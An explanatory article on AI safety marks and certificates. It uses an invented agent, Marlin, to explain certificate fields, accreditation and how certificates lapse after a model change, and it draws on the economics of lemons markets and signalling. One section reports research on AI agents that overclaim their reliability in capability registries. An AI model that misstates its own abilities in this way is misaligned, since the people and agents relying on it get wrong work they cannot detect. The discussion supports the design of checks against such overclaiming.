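# Verifiable safety marks and certificates for AI systems

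## What a verifiable safety mark is

A safety mark is a short, standardised statement that a named object meets a stated safety requirement, in a form that outsiders can check without repeating the assessment. The US government's ENERGY STAR label is a similar mark for energy-efficient appliances. It relies on independent certification to keep consumers' trust, according to *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST. In AI, the object may be a company, a model or a piece of software that acts on a customer's behalf. The mark may be a printed seal, an entry in a public register or a digitally signed record.

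A certificate is the document or digital record behind the mark. It names the object, the requirement, the issuer, the date and the scope. A mark that reports a grade or several ratings instead of a pass is a label. Much of this vocabulary comes from conformity assessment, the practice of demonstrating that things meet requirements. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish its terms in *Conformity assessment* (2020).

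### The five fields

Marlin is an invented AI customer-service agent that answers shoppers' questions in a chat window, looks up their orders and pays refunds. Its maker, Corrie Systems, also invented, sells it to retailers and runs it on A-4, a language model that Corrie rents from another company. A certifier called Halden Assurance has granted Marlin a safety mark. The certificate contains five fields.

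| Field | Entry on Marlin's certificate |
|---|---|
| Object | Marlin 3.1, a deployed agent: the model A-4, Corrie's instructions and filters, and access to the retailer's order database |
| Property | Does not reveal one customer's personal data to another |
| Requirement | Standard CS-7, 2026 edition: at most 5 disclosures in 5,000 scripted attempts to obtain another customer's data |
| Issuer | Halden Assurance, certificate 0412 |
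| Date and scope | Granted 1 March 2026, expires 28 February 2027; text chat in English only |

If any one of these entries is missing, an outsider can no longer check the mark. Without the object, "certified by Halden" might refer to Corrie as a company, the way Corrie writes software, the model A-4 or Marlin itself. Without the property, a retailer sees a pass against CS-7 but cannot judge whether CS-7 tests what the retailer cares about. Without a requirement, "protects customer data" has no threshold, so two careful assessors could examine the same agent and disagree without either making a mistake. If the mark doesn't name its issuer, the retailer has nobody to ask whether it is genuine. Without a date and scope, the retailer cannot tell whether the verdict covers the version now running, or the telephone service that Corrie added in the summer.

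International rules require much the same information. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2021), the standard for third-party marks, the mark or the public information that goes with it must identify the issuer and the aspects covered, and a reader must be able to trace the mark to specific requirements. A checklist from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2019) reproduces the parallel rules for bodies that certify products. The certificate must give the names and addresses of the certifier and client, the date certification was granted, the scope and any expiry date. In those rules, "scope" means the product, the certification scheme and the standard, including the standard's publication date, according to *Scope of certification*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency (ERA). The publication date matters because a 2029 edition of CS-7 might set a different threshold under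 the same name.

In a mark for AI, the object is the easiest field to misread. A certificate for an organisation, such as one under the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, covers how a company runs its work. ISO/IEC's rules for marks therefore forbid companies to display a management-system mark on a product, or in any way that readers could take as a verdict on the product. Corrie could put such a mark on its letterhead but not in Marlin's chat window. A model differs just as much from the system built on it. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that most current assessment examines models in controlled settings, while real effects depend on access controls, safeguards and the organisation around the model. A-4 might refuse every improper request in a laboratory and still leak data through Marlin, because Marlin can read the order database and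 A-4 alone cannot.

### Who assesses, and who vouches for the assessor

Three kinds of assessor can examine Marlin. The assessment is first-party if Corrie does it, or if Corrie hires a consultant who works under its control. It is second-party if a retailer tests Marlin before buying. ISO/IEC also puts consumer groups and product regulators in this class, since they represent users. An assessment by Halden is third-party if Halden is independent of Corrie and has no interest in using Marlin.

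Halden can gather evidence through evaluations, inspections and audits. An evaluation, such as the 5,000 scripted attempts, tests what a model or system does under set conditions. In an inspection, a person examines something directly and judges what they find. For example, an engineer might go through Marlin's database permissions and decide whether they would keep out a determined intruder. An audit is a structured examination of evidence against stated criteria, and it ends in a reasoned report. Halden's auditors might compare a year of Corrie's incident logs with the requirements of CS-7. These terms vary between fields. ISO/IEC calls the scripted attempts "testing", and some AI researchers use "evaluation" for any measurement of a system or of the company behind it.

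None of these activities produces a mark by itself. Someone has to decide, on the evidence, that Marlin meets the requirement, and then issue a statement saying so. The statement is a declaration if the developer issues it, and a certification if it comes from an independent body, called the certifier. Under the rules that USDA reproduces, the people who make the decision must not have taken part in the evaluation.

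A retailer who has never heard of Halden needs some reason to trust it, and accreditation supplies one. Accreditation is formal recognition by a higher body that a certifier is competent and impartial. The chain behind Marlin's mark therefore runs as follows:

1. A standards body writes CS-7, which fixes the requirement and, ideally, the test method.
2. An accreditation body examines Halden's staff, procedures and independence, and recognises it as fit to certify against CS-7.
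3. Halden assesses Marlin, decides and issues the certificate.
4. Corrie displays the mark under an agreement with Halden, which repeats parts of the assessment at intervals (the trade's word is "surveillance") to keep the certificate valid.

An outsider can trace a certificate back through the chain if each link names the one above it. UKAS, the British accreditation body, requires accredited certificates to show the accreditation symbol or state that the certifier is accredited and by whom. Accreditors have begun to apply the same system to AI. India's accreditation board, NABCB, uses its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) to review the paperwork of certifiers in this field. According to Carnahan and Phelps, the accreditation bodies at the top of the chain attest that they themselves follow the international standard for accreditors, and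 staff from similar bodies assess one another.

### Authentic and correct

Checking a mark can mean checking that it is authentic, which requires that Halden issued it to this product and has not since withdrawn it. It can also mean the separate task of checking that the verdict is correct, in this case that Marlin keeps customers' data apart.

Authenticity is the easier of the two to check. A retailer looks up the certificate number with Halden, compares the version and expiry date, and confirms with the accreditation body that Halden holds the accreditation it advertises. This takes minutes and requires no knowledge of AI. Certifiers must keep information on the products they have certified and confirm on request whether a given certificate is valid. ISO/IEC also requires owners of marks to protect them legally and design them against counterfeiting, and suggests scannable codes and shared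 digital ledgers as ways to do this. Cryptography can make a mark very hard to forge, but it doesn't improve the quality of the test behind it.

Correctness depends on things the retailer cannot look up. Carnahan and Phelps name the main ones: the competence, consistency and impartiality of the assessor, the kinds of assessment it carried out, and whether the standard suits its purpose. In their example of an unsuitable standard, one that covers a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element cannot give confidence that the pot is electrically safe, however carefully the laboratory works. CS-7 could fail in the same way. If all 5,000 scripted attempts come from callers who ask outright for another person's address, Marlin might pass and still give the address to a caller who pretends to be that person. The mark would be authentic and Halden would have followed the standard exactly, but the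 property in the second field would be false.

A verdict also depends on how much the assessor took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable AI, recommends that auditors report this openly on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, which the paper regards as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, they could rule out material deception by the company. The paper considers the upper two levels not yet feasible. A pass-or-fail seal doesn't show where the assessment falls on such a scale unless the scope field includes it.

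Even a correct verdict has limited legal force by itself. ISO/IEC notes that a statement of conformity is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

### After the model changes

In June 2026 Corrie replaces A-4 with a newer model, A-5. The chat window, instructions and filters stay the same, and Corrie still calls the product Marlin. The certificate is genuine and expires in eight months, but nobody has made the 5,000 attempts against A-5, which may protect data better or worse than A-4 did.

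Product certification has a procedure for this. Under the rules in the USDA checklist, Corrie must tell Halden without delay about modifications that may affect its ability to meet the requirements. Halden may then re-evaluate Marlin, make a new certification decision and issue a revised certificate. If Marlin no longer meets the requirement, Halden can narrow the certificate's scope, suspend it until Corrie fixes the fault, or withdraw it. If Corrie doesn't report a modification, this process doesn't start, and the old certificate stays in the register until Halden's next round of surveillance.

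How much a retailer can find out alone depends on the wording of the object field. The entry on Marlin's certificate names A-4, so a retailer who hears about the switch can see that the certificate does not cover the new system. If the entry had said only "Marlin", the mark would have carried over to A-5 with no visible change. The retailer still has to hear about the switch, however. Because Marlin runs on Corrie's servers, the retailer has only Corrie's word for which system is in use, unless there are technical aids such as remote attestation, in which computer hardware signs a statement about the software it is running.

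Brundage and colleagues think that conclusions about AI can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse automatically when a key condition fails. Marlin's certificate would then need a line such as "valid only while the agent runs on A-4", and some way to detect when the agent is no longer running on A-4.

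### Claims, scores, model cards, audit reports and licences

Several other documents offer reassurance about AI systems, and readers easily take them for marks.

The statement "Marlin never leaks your data" on Corrie's website is a bare claim because it names no requirement or test. Corrie could do better by testing Marlin against CS-7 and signing a declaration that fills in all five fields and lists Corrie as the issuer. Such a declaration works as a mark only to the extent that outsiders can check it. Carnahan and Phelps say that suppliers' declarations generally suit cases where the consequences of failure are small, penalties deter false declarations, or someone can get bad products off the market.

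A benchmark score measures a model under one test's conditions. If A-4 gets 92% on a privacy test, the score comes with no threshold for whether 92% is enough, and it does not cover Marlin.

A model card is a developer's own summary of a model, including its known limitations. It can hold far more information than a mark, and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) suggests that outside auditors could build on such documents. However, nobody independent has confirmed its contents. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that companies have an incentive to disclose little, because a company that documents its system's faults gives regulators, litigants and competitors a list of them, while a rival that publishes little avoids this exposure.

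An audit report contains the evidence, reasoning, doubts and recommendations that a mark leaves out, so parts of it are often confidential. Brundage and colleagues would give the full version to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. The report is more informative than the mark, but reading it takes an afternoon and some expertise, which a shopper in a chat window doesn't have.

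A licence is permission to release a system. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, treats licensing as certification that is compulsory before release. It describes a mandate for all AI systems as impractical and reports a concern that licensing would favour established companies. An agent without a voluntary mark may still be excellent, since its maker may never have applied for one, but an agent without a required licence cannot lawfully be sold.

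### The idea in AI policy

By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether any of them acted accordingly. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report by Miles Brundage and 58 co-authors, proposed that developers make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that people can support or challenge with evidence and argument. The standard of proof is deliberately looser than in mathematics or formal software verification, so evidence may make a claim likely without making it certain.

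*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* divides the means of supporting such claims into institutional, software and hardware mechanisms, and makes ten recommendations across the three. The institutional mechanisms are third-party auditing, red teaming (looking for a system's flaws by acting as an attacker would), bounties for outsiders who report bias or safety faults, and the sharing of incidents. The software mechanisms are audit trails, research into how models reach their outputs, and machine learning that protects privacy. The hardware mechanisms are secure chips, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and public funding of computing for academics so that they can test companies' claims. The report says little about marks themselves, though it mentions Fairtrade and organic labels as possible precedents. It also acknowledges that some important claims cannot be verified,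 and that governments and standards bodies will still need to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

A year later, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) described the intermediary's role more precisely. An auditor sees information that a company cannot publish and testifies to whether the company's claims are true. This builds trust only if people trust the auditor and failing an audit has real consequences. Both conditions also apply to Halden.

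In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage later narrowed the question to how a company or government could show that its AI is not a significant danger to third parties. Outsiders should have high confidence that the developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others cause one, or let thieves steal the means to do so. They should also be able to rely on its statements about risks and about how people use its technology, know that it has no current plan to do harm, and get visible warning if that changed. Brundage avoided the word "safety" because many in AI use it only for accidents, and he thought full verifiability was sometimes too high a bar.

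Marlin's mark, with its single property and 5,000 attempts, is very different from this. A laboratory cannot test a plan as it would a software feature, and a general-purpose system has too many uses to list in a scope field. Brundage adds that the evidence needed to reassure outsiders may compromise security, privacy or trade secrets. He is encouraged by arms control, where rival states worked out inspections of each other's nuclear weapon facilities, and by the routine inspection of chemical plants, which protects their owners' intellectual property.

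## Why buyers cannot tell safer AI from less safe AI, and what a mark changes

Corrie knows far more about how Marlin behaves than the retailers who buy it, a gap economists call information asymmetry. A retailer who can't tell how safe a system is has no reason to pay extra for a safer one, so a developer who spends money on safety risks losing sales to one who doesn't. A safety mark is meant to give retailers a way to judge how safe a system is.

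The argument for a safety mark depends on five premises: buyers cannot see how safe a product is, this drives safer products out of the market, the mark is harder for an unsafe seller to obtain than for a safe one, buyers act on the mark, and the harm in question falls on the buyers themselves. Each premise is true in some AI markets but not in others.

### What a buyer can see

Economists sort the qualities of a product by the point at which a buyer can judge them.

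| Attribute | When an outsider can judge it | Example from Marlin |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Before buying | Price and speed of reply |
| Experience | After some use | Whether it finds the right order |
| Credence | Only from many observations or at great cost | How often it gives one customer's data to another |
| Potemkin | Never, without inside information | How thoroughly Corrie tested it before release |

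*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) applies the last two classes to AI. Credence attributes, such as whether a system is biased or protects privacy across a wide range of settings, show up only as trends. Potemkin attributes mostly concern the process behind a product, such as whether the developer followed its own ethics principles. The paper puts security in both classes, which makes sense because an outsider can probe a system for weaknesses but cannot see who inside the company has access to it.

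Using a product may not reveal a credence attribute. Suppose 50 people a year try to trick a retailer's copy of Marlin into giving them another customer's address. If Marlin leaks an address once in 1,000 attempts, the retailer has about a 95% chance of having no leaks that year. If it leaks one once in 100 attempts, the chance is still about 60%. Most retailers would therefore have no leaks in a year with either version, and some would not notice a leak when it happened. Halden, with its 5,000 scripted attempts, would expect about 5 leaks from the first version and 50 from the second. Cihon and colleagues say a main reason for certification is that an organised third party can collect data that no single customer has.

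Much ordinary AI output is also hard for buyers to judge, even after they have used it. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) gives the examples of fluent answers with invented citations, programs that fail only in rare cases, and legal advice that sounds convincing to non-lawyers. It also cites experiments by Biermann and others in which people regarded algorithmic advice as a credence good even after using it repeatedly.

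However, the seller may not know how safe the system is either, which weakens the premise. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) says that measuring the safety of an AI system may be extremely difficult even for people who understand its technical details. If Corrie has never measured how often Marlin leaks, neither Corrie nor the buyer knows the rate, and an overconfident Corrie will spend too little on safety without hiding anything. Halden's assessment would then produce information that nobody had before. Buyers also differ in how much they can learn, since a bank with its own testing staff can discover things before signing a contract that a small shop never would.

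### How unsafe products drive out safe ones

When buyers can't judge quality, sellers of good products suffer as well as buyers. Akerlof (1970) explained why in *The Market for "Lemons"*, using the example of second-hand cars. The owner of a car knows whether it is good or a "lemon" (a bad car), but buyers can't tell, so both sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owner of a good car, who keeps it. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, buyers lower their offers, and more owners withdraw their cars.

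The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose 100 developers each have one system to sell. Fifty systems are safe, and each is worth 100 to buyers and costs 80 to make. The other fifty are unsafe, and each is worth 40 and costs 30. If buyers could tell which systems were safe, all 100 would sell. The gain from each sale, meaning the system's value to the buyer minus its cost, would be 20 for a safe system and 10 for an unsafe one, for a total of 1,500.

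Buyers can't tell safe systems from unsafe ones, so they offer 70, the average value. A safe system costs its developer 80, so the safe developers leave. Buyers realise that only unsafe systems remain and lower their offer to 40. The unsafe developers keep selling. The total gain falls from 1,500 to 500, even though nobody has lied and every buyer got what they paid for.

The result depends on the share of systems that are safe. If it were two-thirds, the average value would be 80, just enough to keep the safe developers in business. With many grades of quality, the outcome can be worse. In Akerlof's used-car model, quality runs evenly from 0 to 2, and buyers value every car at one and a half times what its owner does. At a price *p*, owners offer only cars that are worth less than *p* to them. The average car on sale is therefore worth *p*/2 to its owner and three-quarters of *p* to a buyer,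 so buyers won't pay *p*. This is true at any price, so no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

Akerlof pointed out that markets develop remedies. Guarantees move the risk to the seller, brand names let customers retaliate by not buying again, and licences keep out the least competent. AI companies already use some of these. Tomei, Jain and Franklin report in *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) that AI providers have offered customers unlimited indemnities to keep up sales.

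These remedies work less well when customers can't recognise a failure. In their review *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) describe brands and experience as the most common forms of reassurance, but rarely sufficient ones. They note that warranties are uncommon for professional services because clients have difficulty judging the service even afterwards. A retailer can't claim on Marlin's guarantee for a leak that nobody noticed. According to Askell and colleagues, waiting for failures to come to light has a further drawback in AI, because some failures could be irreversible or catastrophic.

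Relying on brands also favours companies that customers already know. Dranove and Jin mention the common belief that good reviews in the magazine *Consumer Reports* were critical to the success of Japanese carmakers in the United States in the 1970s. A trusted mark could similarly help an unknown AI developer with a safe product.

### Why safe developers do not simply publish their evidence

In theory, the fifty safe developers would solve the problem themselves by publishing their test results. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out the reasoning, known as unravelling, in 1981. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes the steps. The firm with the best news discloses it. The audience then concludes that any silent firm has worse news, so the firm with the second-best news discloses too, and this continues until every firm has disclosed.

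Autor (2004), in *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, gives an example with paintings whose values to their sellers are spread evenly from $0 to $100,000. Each painting is worth 50% more to buyers, but only the sellers know its value until someone offers free, reliable appraisals. Sellers whose paintings are worth at least $75,000 to them get appraisals first. An unappraised painting is then worth only $56,250 to a buyer on average, so the sellers of the best remaining paintings get appraisals too. That lowers the average value of the rest to about $42,000, and the process continues down to the painting worth nothing.

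This result depends on several conditions, and AI meets few of them. If it met them all, marks would appear without any policy, and buyers could safely assume that an unmarked system was bad.

For voluntary disclosure to inform buyers fully, proof must be credible and free. In Autor's example, where an appraisal costs $5,000, sellers don't appraise or sell paintings worth less than $10,000 to them. Proof about AI is expensive, and a developer's own test results are not fully credible, because the developer chose which tests to run and which to publish. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one model has the lower lifetime cost. Every figure can be accurate even if the salesman leaves out models and conditions that would make that model look worse.

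Buyers must also treat silence as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory games in which senders with private information disclosed it to receivers when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback on their guesses. Withholding was sensible, since senders predicted receivers' behaviour accurately on average. A VoxEU article on the research concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

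When an AI developer publishes no test results, even a suspicious buyer may be unable to tell whether the developer ran no tests or ran them and withheld bad results.

Another condition is that the audience agrees on what counts as good. The CLS Blue Sky Blog discusses firms that stay silent because they are unsure what their audience wants. An AI developer might likewise hesitate to disclose how often its model refuses requests, because a school may see a high rate as a safety feature while a security researcher sees it as a defect.

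Competition can also discourage disclosure. The economist V. Joseph Hotz describes markets in which a firm with a high-quality product does not disclose its quality, even though disclosure is free. Better-informed customers would switch more readily between products, so firms would have to cut prices and all of them would earn less.

Dranove and Jin conclude from the evidence that unravelling often does not occur in practice, and that third-party disclosure is therefore needed. A mark supplies the credible proof that the theory assumes. Buyers who know the mark well are also more likely to notice when it is missing.

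### The mark has to cost unsafe sellers more

If an unsafe developer can get the mark as easily as a safe one, buyers learn nothing from it. Michael Spence stated the general condition in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which considers employers who can't observe how productive an applicant is but can see how much education the applicant has. In his numerical example, one kind of worker is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. An amount of education *y* costs the first kind *y* and the second kind *y*/2, in effort as well as money.

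Suppose the employer pays 2 to everyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers skip college if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, and the more productive ones go if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold for any *y\** between 1 and 2, so the employer can tell the two kinds apart perfectly, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive. If education cost both kinds the same, they would all make the same choice.

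The AI market from the previous example works the same way. If buyers trust the mark, they pay 100 for a marked system and 40 for an unmarked one.

| Developer | Profit without the mark | Profit with the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 40 − 80 = −40, so it leaves | 100 − 80 = 20, minus the cost of the mark |
| Unsafe | 40 − 30 = 10 | 100 − 30 = 70, minus the cost of the mark |

A safe developer returns to the market if the mark costs it at most 20. An unsafe developer doesn't try to get the mark if that would cost it at least 60, since it already earns 10 without it. The mark restores the market only if both conditions hold.

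Certifiers don't normally charge unsafe applicants three times as much, so the difference in cost has to come from the assessment. Suppose Halden charges 10 per attempt and allows retries. A safe system passes the first time. If an unsafe system has a one-in-six chance of passing each attempt, its developer needs six attempts on average and pays 60, which is just enough to deter the developer. If the chance is one in three, the average cost is 30 and developers of unsafe systems will buy marks too. Buyers will eventually find out, and the price of a marked system will fall towards the old average of 70.

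Two of the recommendations by Cihon and colleagues each match one part of this condition. Assessments should not be onerous, because developers who meet the criteria may otherwise decline to take part. Failing an assessment should damage a developer's reputation or sales. Publishing the names of developers who fail would give unsafe applicants more to lose without raising the fee for safe ones.

An unsafe developer can also get the mark honestly, by making its system safe. In the example, this costs an extra 50 per system. With a fee of 10, the developer would earn 10 whether or not it made the system safe, and with a lower fee it would earn more by making it safe. A mark may therefore change what developers build as well as what buyers know. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, which found that certified companies were more likely to have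 environmental practices in place, and that companies with these practices performed better. These are correlations, and companies that already cared about the environment may have been the first to apply.

The condition can fail because the cost of a mark per system also depends on how many systems a developer sells. A large developer spreads the cost of an assessment over many sales, but a small one may have to pay 25 per system, in which case it won't seek the mark however safe its product is. Cihon and colleagues note that some studies of other industries found that companies with higher revenues implemented certification more thoroughly because they could afford to.

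Marks also use up resources. In Spence's model, raising *y\** makes the productive workers worse off and gives the employer no new information. In the AI example, a mark that costs safe developers the full 20 brings them back to the market, but the total gain stays at 500, the same as without them.

A mark can even harm a market that was working. Suppose that 70 of the 100 systems are safe. Buyers then offer 82, everyone sells, and the total gain is 1,700. If Halden introduces a mark that costs 10, every safe developer wants one, because a safe developer earns 10 with the mark and only 2 without it. The total gain falls to 1,000. A small safe developer that can't afford the mark has to close, because buyers who used to offer 82 now assume that an unmarked system is probably unsafe. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim argue more generally that costly certification can lower overall welfare and can drive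 out good producers by lowering the average quality of uncertified goods.

This comparison assumes that the mix of safe and unsafe developers is fixed, which makes the market without marks look better than it would be. At a common price of 82, a safe developer earns 2 and an unsafe one earns 52. Developers who can choose how much to spend on safety would soon spend less, and unsafe products would drive out safe ones, as in Akerlof's model.

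### Agents that advertise their own abilities

AI agents have begun to hire other agents. An agent that needs help with part of a task can search a public registry where other agents list their skills. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) examines two protocols for this, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent. Both describe how to call on a skill, but neither has a field for how often the agent performs it correctly. In Mittal's example, a planning agent reviewing a contract passes some clauses to another agent, which returns a neat and confident summary that is wrong, and the planning agent has no sign of the error.

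Mittal's model has agents of high and low reliability. Advertising is free and nobody checks it, so an unreliable agent copies whatever a reliable one puts in its listing. Mittal proves that listings then carry no information and customers place the same average level of trust in every agent. Providers therefore won't pay to make their agents more reliable, because customers wouldn't notice. The remedy is a credential that costs an unreliable agent more to get than a reliable one. An agent can earn it by passing test tasks whose answers the customer already knows or by getting a signed statement from an independent evaluator. Providers stop overclaiming once the extra cost exceeds what they gain from overclaiming.

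Mittal illustrates the result with a simulation in which reliable agents are right 92% of the time, unreliable ones are right 55% of the time, and providers revise their choices over many rounds.

- Without checks, the share of providers who invest in reliability falls from half to almost none within a few rounds, and customers get correct answers about 55% of the time.
- If the cost of an overclaim is one and a half times the gain, 58% of providers invest and customers get close to 92%.
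- The change from one outcome to the other comes where the cost equals the gain.
- In a chain of five agents, each passing work to the next, the result is correct about 5% of the time without checks. It stays above 80% if each step also includes a verification that catches half the errors.

The simulation involves no real AI agents. Mittal chose the reliability figures and says they are not evidence about real systems. The proof also assumes that providers know how reliable their agents are, but elsewhere Mittal treats the typical failure as an agent that misjudges its own ability. A high penalty for overclaiming would not deter a provider who shares the agent's mistake, though a good test would still catch it.

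### Buyers who choose on price and speed

Zhang and colleagues drop the earlier assumption that buyers understand the mark and pay accordingly. In their model, two firms sell AI services, and each chooses between an ordinary AI model and a more reliable one that is slower and costs more to develop and run. A firm that chooses the reliable one can then buy certification, and finally both firms set their prices. The certificates are always truthful. Every user notices price and speed, but only some understand a certificate, and the reliable firm has to spend more on certification to increase their number.

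On average, users will pay an extra λ*v* − ℓ for the reliable model, where *v* is what the greater reliability is worth to a user, λ is the share of users who understand the certificate, and ℓ is the cost of the slower service. Users who don't understand the certificate benefit from reliability just as much, but only after buying the product, so it doesn't affect what they are willing to pay.

The paper's profit formulas imply that, before counting development and certification costs, a firm gains from being the only reliable one if λ*v* − ℓ is larger than the extra cost of serving each user. In the earlier example, a safe system is worth 60 more than an unsafe one and costs 50 more, so even if it is just as fast, more than five-sixths of users would have to understand the mark for the firm to gain.

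If the cost of developing the reliable model is low enough, both firms build it, and if it is high enough, neither does. In between, one firm may build it and charge a higher price while the other sells the ordinary model for less. In some cases, though, the analysis allows two outcomes, with either both firms building the reliable model or neither. Zhang and colleagues also find a range, which they call a quality trap, where both firms stay with the ordinary model even though users and firms taken together would be better off if one firm switched.

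The certificates in this model are never false, so better auditing would not help. The authors recommend standard, readable evaluations that let more users reward reliability. They think minimum standards suit uses where the stakes are high for almost everyone, as in medicine, but are wasteful for casual drafting, where a fast, cheap tool may be the better choice. Liability would directly raise the cost of unreliable AI, whether or not users understand the certificates.

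The model is theoretical, with two firms, one round and no data. Each firm charges everyone the same price. A developer who could sell separately to hospitals that understand certificates might charge them close to the full value, and would not need five-sixths of the whole market. Users in the model also draw no conclusion from the absence of a certificate. Still, the model explains how competition can make matters worse, because firms will compete on speed, convenience and price if those are all customers can see.

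Two American labels show that buyers sometimes respond to a mark. NTIA's *Market Development* (2024) suggests that certification could create a market for trustworthy AI, as ENERGY STAR did for efficient appliances and LEED did for buildings. About 1,700 manufacturers and 1,200 retailers work with ENERGY STAR, and the programme estimates that a typical household can save about $450 a year. That saving appears on the household's electricity bill, but a retailer who buys a safer Marlin gets no similar record of the leaks it prevented. NTIA also passes on a warning that new certification schemes have difficulty gaining enough legitimacy.

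A better reply to the objection is that marks don't need to persuade everyone. A few large organisations can make a mark matter by requiring it from suppliers or offering financial incentives for it. Tomei and colleagues discuss three ways this could happen.

The first is procurement. The US Department of Defense has an annual budget of $916 billion, and companies that want its contracts must meet its standards. Its cybersecurity certification has three levels, with compulsory compliance checks. Companies such as Walmart and Apple also set conditions for their suppliers. Buyers this large can afford specialists who understand certificates, and their demands affect products that other customers buy too. But compliance is expensive and may keep smaller suppliers out.

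Insurance premiums can make hidden differences in safety visible to buyers. If an insurer charged 60 more to cover an unmarked system, a buyer who had never heard of the mark would still notice the higher premium. Tomei and colleagues describe how rising premiums led owners of commercial buildings to fit new roofs and make other improvements. Dranove and Jin describe an older precedent. In 1894 an association of American fire insurers founded a bureau to test electrical devices for a fee. The bureau later became Underwriters Laboratories, one of the best-known certifiers in the world.

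Insurers of AI face three problems that fire insurers did not. They can't easily see why a system fails, and the law on who pays is unsettled. Many products also run on the same few models, so one fault could produce claims from many industries at once. A mark would help with the first problem if its test predicted losses, but not with the other two.

Investors can ask about safety before they put money into a company. Tomei and colleagues note that 1,395 investors, who together manage $59 trillion, have endorsed the UN's principles for responsible investment, which include attention to information outside the financial accounts. But endorsing principles requires little of investors, and the case studies are less encouraging than they look because the pressure came once the failure was plain to see. The oil company BP changed its practices under pressure from investors after the Deepwater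 Horizon spill of 2010, and the video-call company Zoom brought in outside security auditors after its weaknesses had come under public scrutiny. A safety mark has to work before a failure becomes obvious. Tomei and colleagues don't claim that market forces alone can protect society.

### Harm to people outside the sale

An insurer or a careful buyer tries to limit its own losses. Suppose each unsafe system also does 30 of damage to people who neither bought nor sold it, for example by helping a customer write fraudulent messages. Selling an unsafe system still brings its buyer and seller a combined gain of 10, but society as a whole loses 20.

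Even with a perfect mark, the fifty unsafe systems still do 1,500 of damage. The safe developers return and sell at 100, but the unsafe ones continue to sell at 40 because their customers don't bear the damage. A charge of more than 10 on each unsafe system would end these sales, but a mark imposes no charge.

The damage does fall if the mark is cheap enough to make unsafe developers switch. Bystanders then benefit only because the safety that buyers want for themselves happens to protect others too. If a safety feature protects only bystanders, buyers will value a system at 40 with or without it. A system with the feature that costs 80 to make won't sell for enough to cover that cost, even if buyers know it is safe.

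Economists call such damage a negative externality. Askell and colleagues give several examples from AI. Biased software that predicts whether an accused person will reoffend harms the accused, but the customer is a court. A disaster caused by a faulty system in critical infrastructure could affect a large part of society. Other harms, such as the loss of trust in online information, are so diffuse that it may be hard to hold any one company responsible. People in the future may also suffer, and they cannot influence today's companies by buying from a competitor.

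Some buyers do care about others. Cihon and colleagues point out that companies have more reason to meet ethical standards if they can prove their compliance to customers who value it. A government, as a buyer, can also demand more safety than it needs for itself, because it answers to the people who might get hurt. How much a mark helps bystanders depends on how much such buyers will pay for safety.

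Competition between developers puts further pressure on safety. In the example, a safe developer has a margin of 20 to cover the cost of the mark. If the assessment takes three months and a rival uses the time to win customers worth 25 per system, the developer would lose more than that margin even if the mark were free.

Askell and colleagues describe how this can turn into a race to the bottom. They assume that being first is worth more than being second, and that money and time spent on safety could have gone into speed. One company cuts its safety work and moves ahead. The others expect to finish lower, so they cut theirs too. The companies may end up in much the same order as before, but with riskier systems than any of them wanted.

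This depends on a real advantage to being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers in other industries have often done better because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. To study a bad case, they also assume that companies care only about profit, though they don't believe this. Pharmaceutical companies also gain from speed, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them.

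Companies can escape such a race if each keeps up its safety work, expecting the others to do the same. The factors that Askell and colleagues say make this easier include trust between developers and limited losses for a company that keeps up its safety work when others do not. A mark could supply some of that trust even if no customer looked at it, because rivals could use it to check on one another. It would have to cover what developers do before release, including how much they test and what results would make them delay. These are Potemkin attributes, so the certifier would need access to the company's internal operations.

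## Certificates for organisations

A management-system audit gives a certifier access to a company's internal operations. A management system consists of the policies, roles, records and routine checks a company uses to run part of its work, and an auditor can examine it without testing any product. The main management-system standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. According to ISO (2023), it suits organisations of any size and type that provide or use AI-based products or services.

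### What the standard requires

According to an article by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assign responsibility for its AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, says a company must also assess the impact of its systems and define which risks it will accept.

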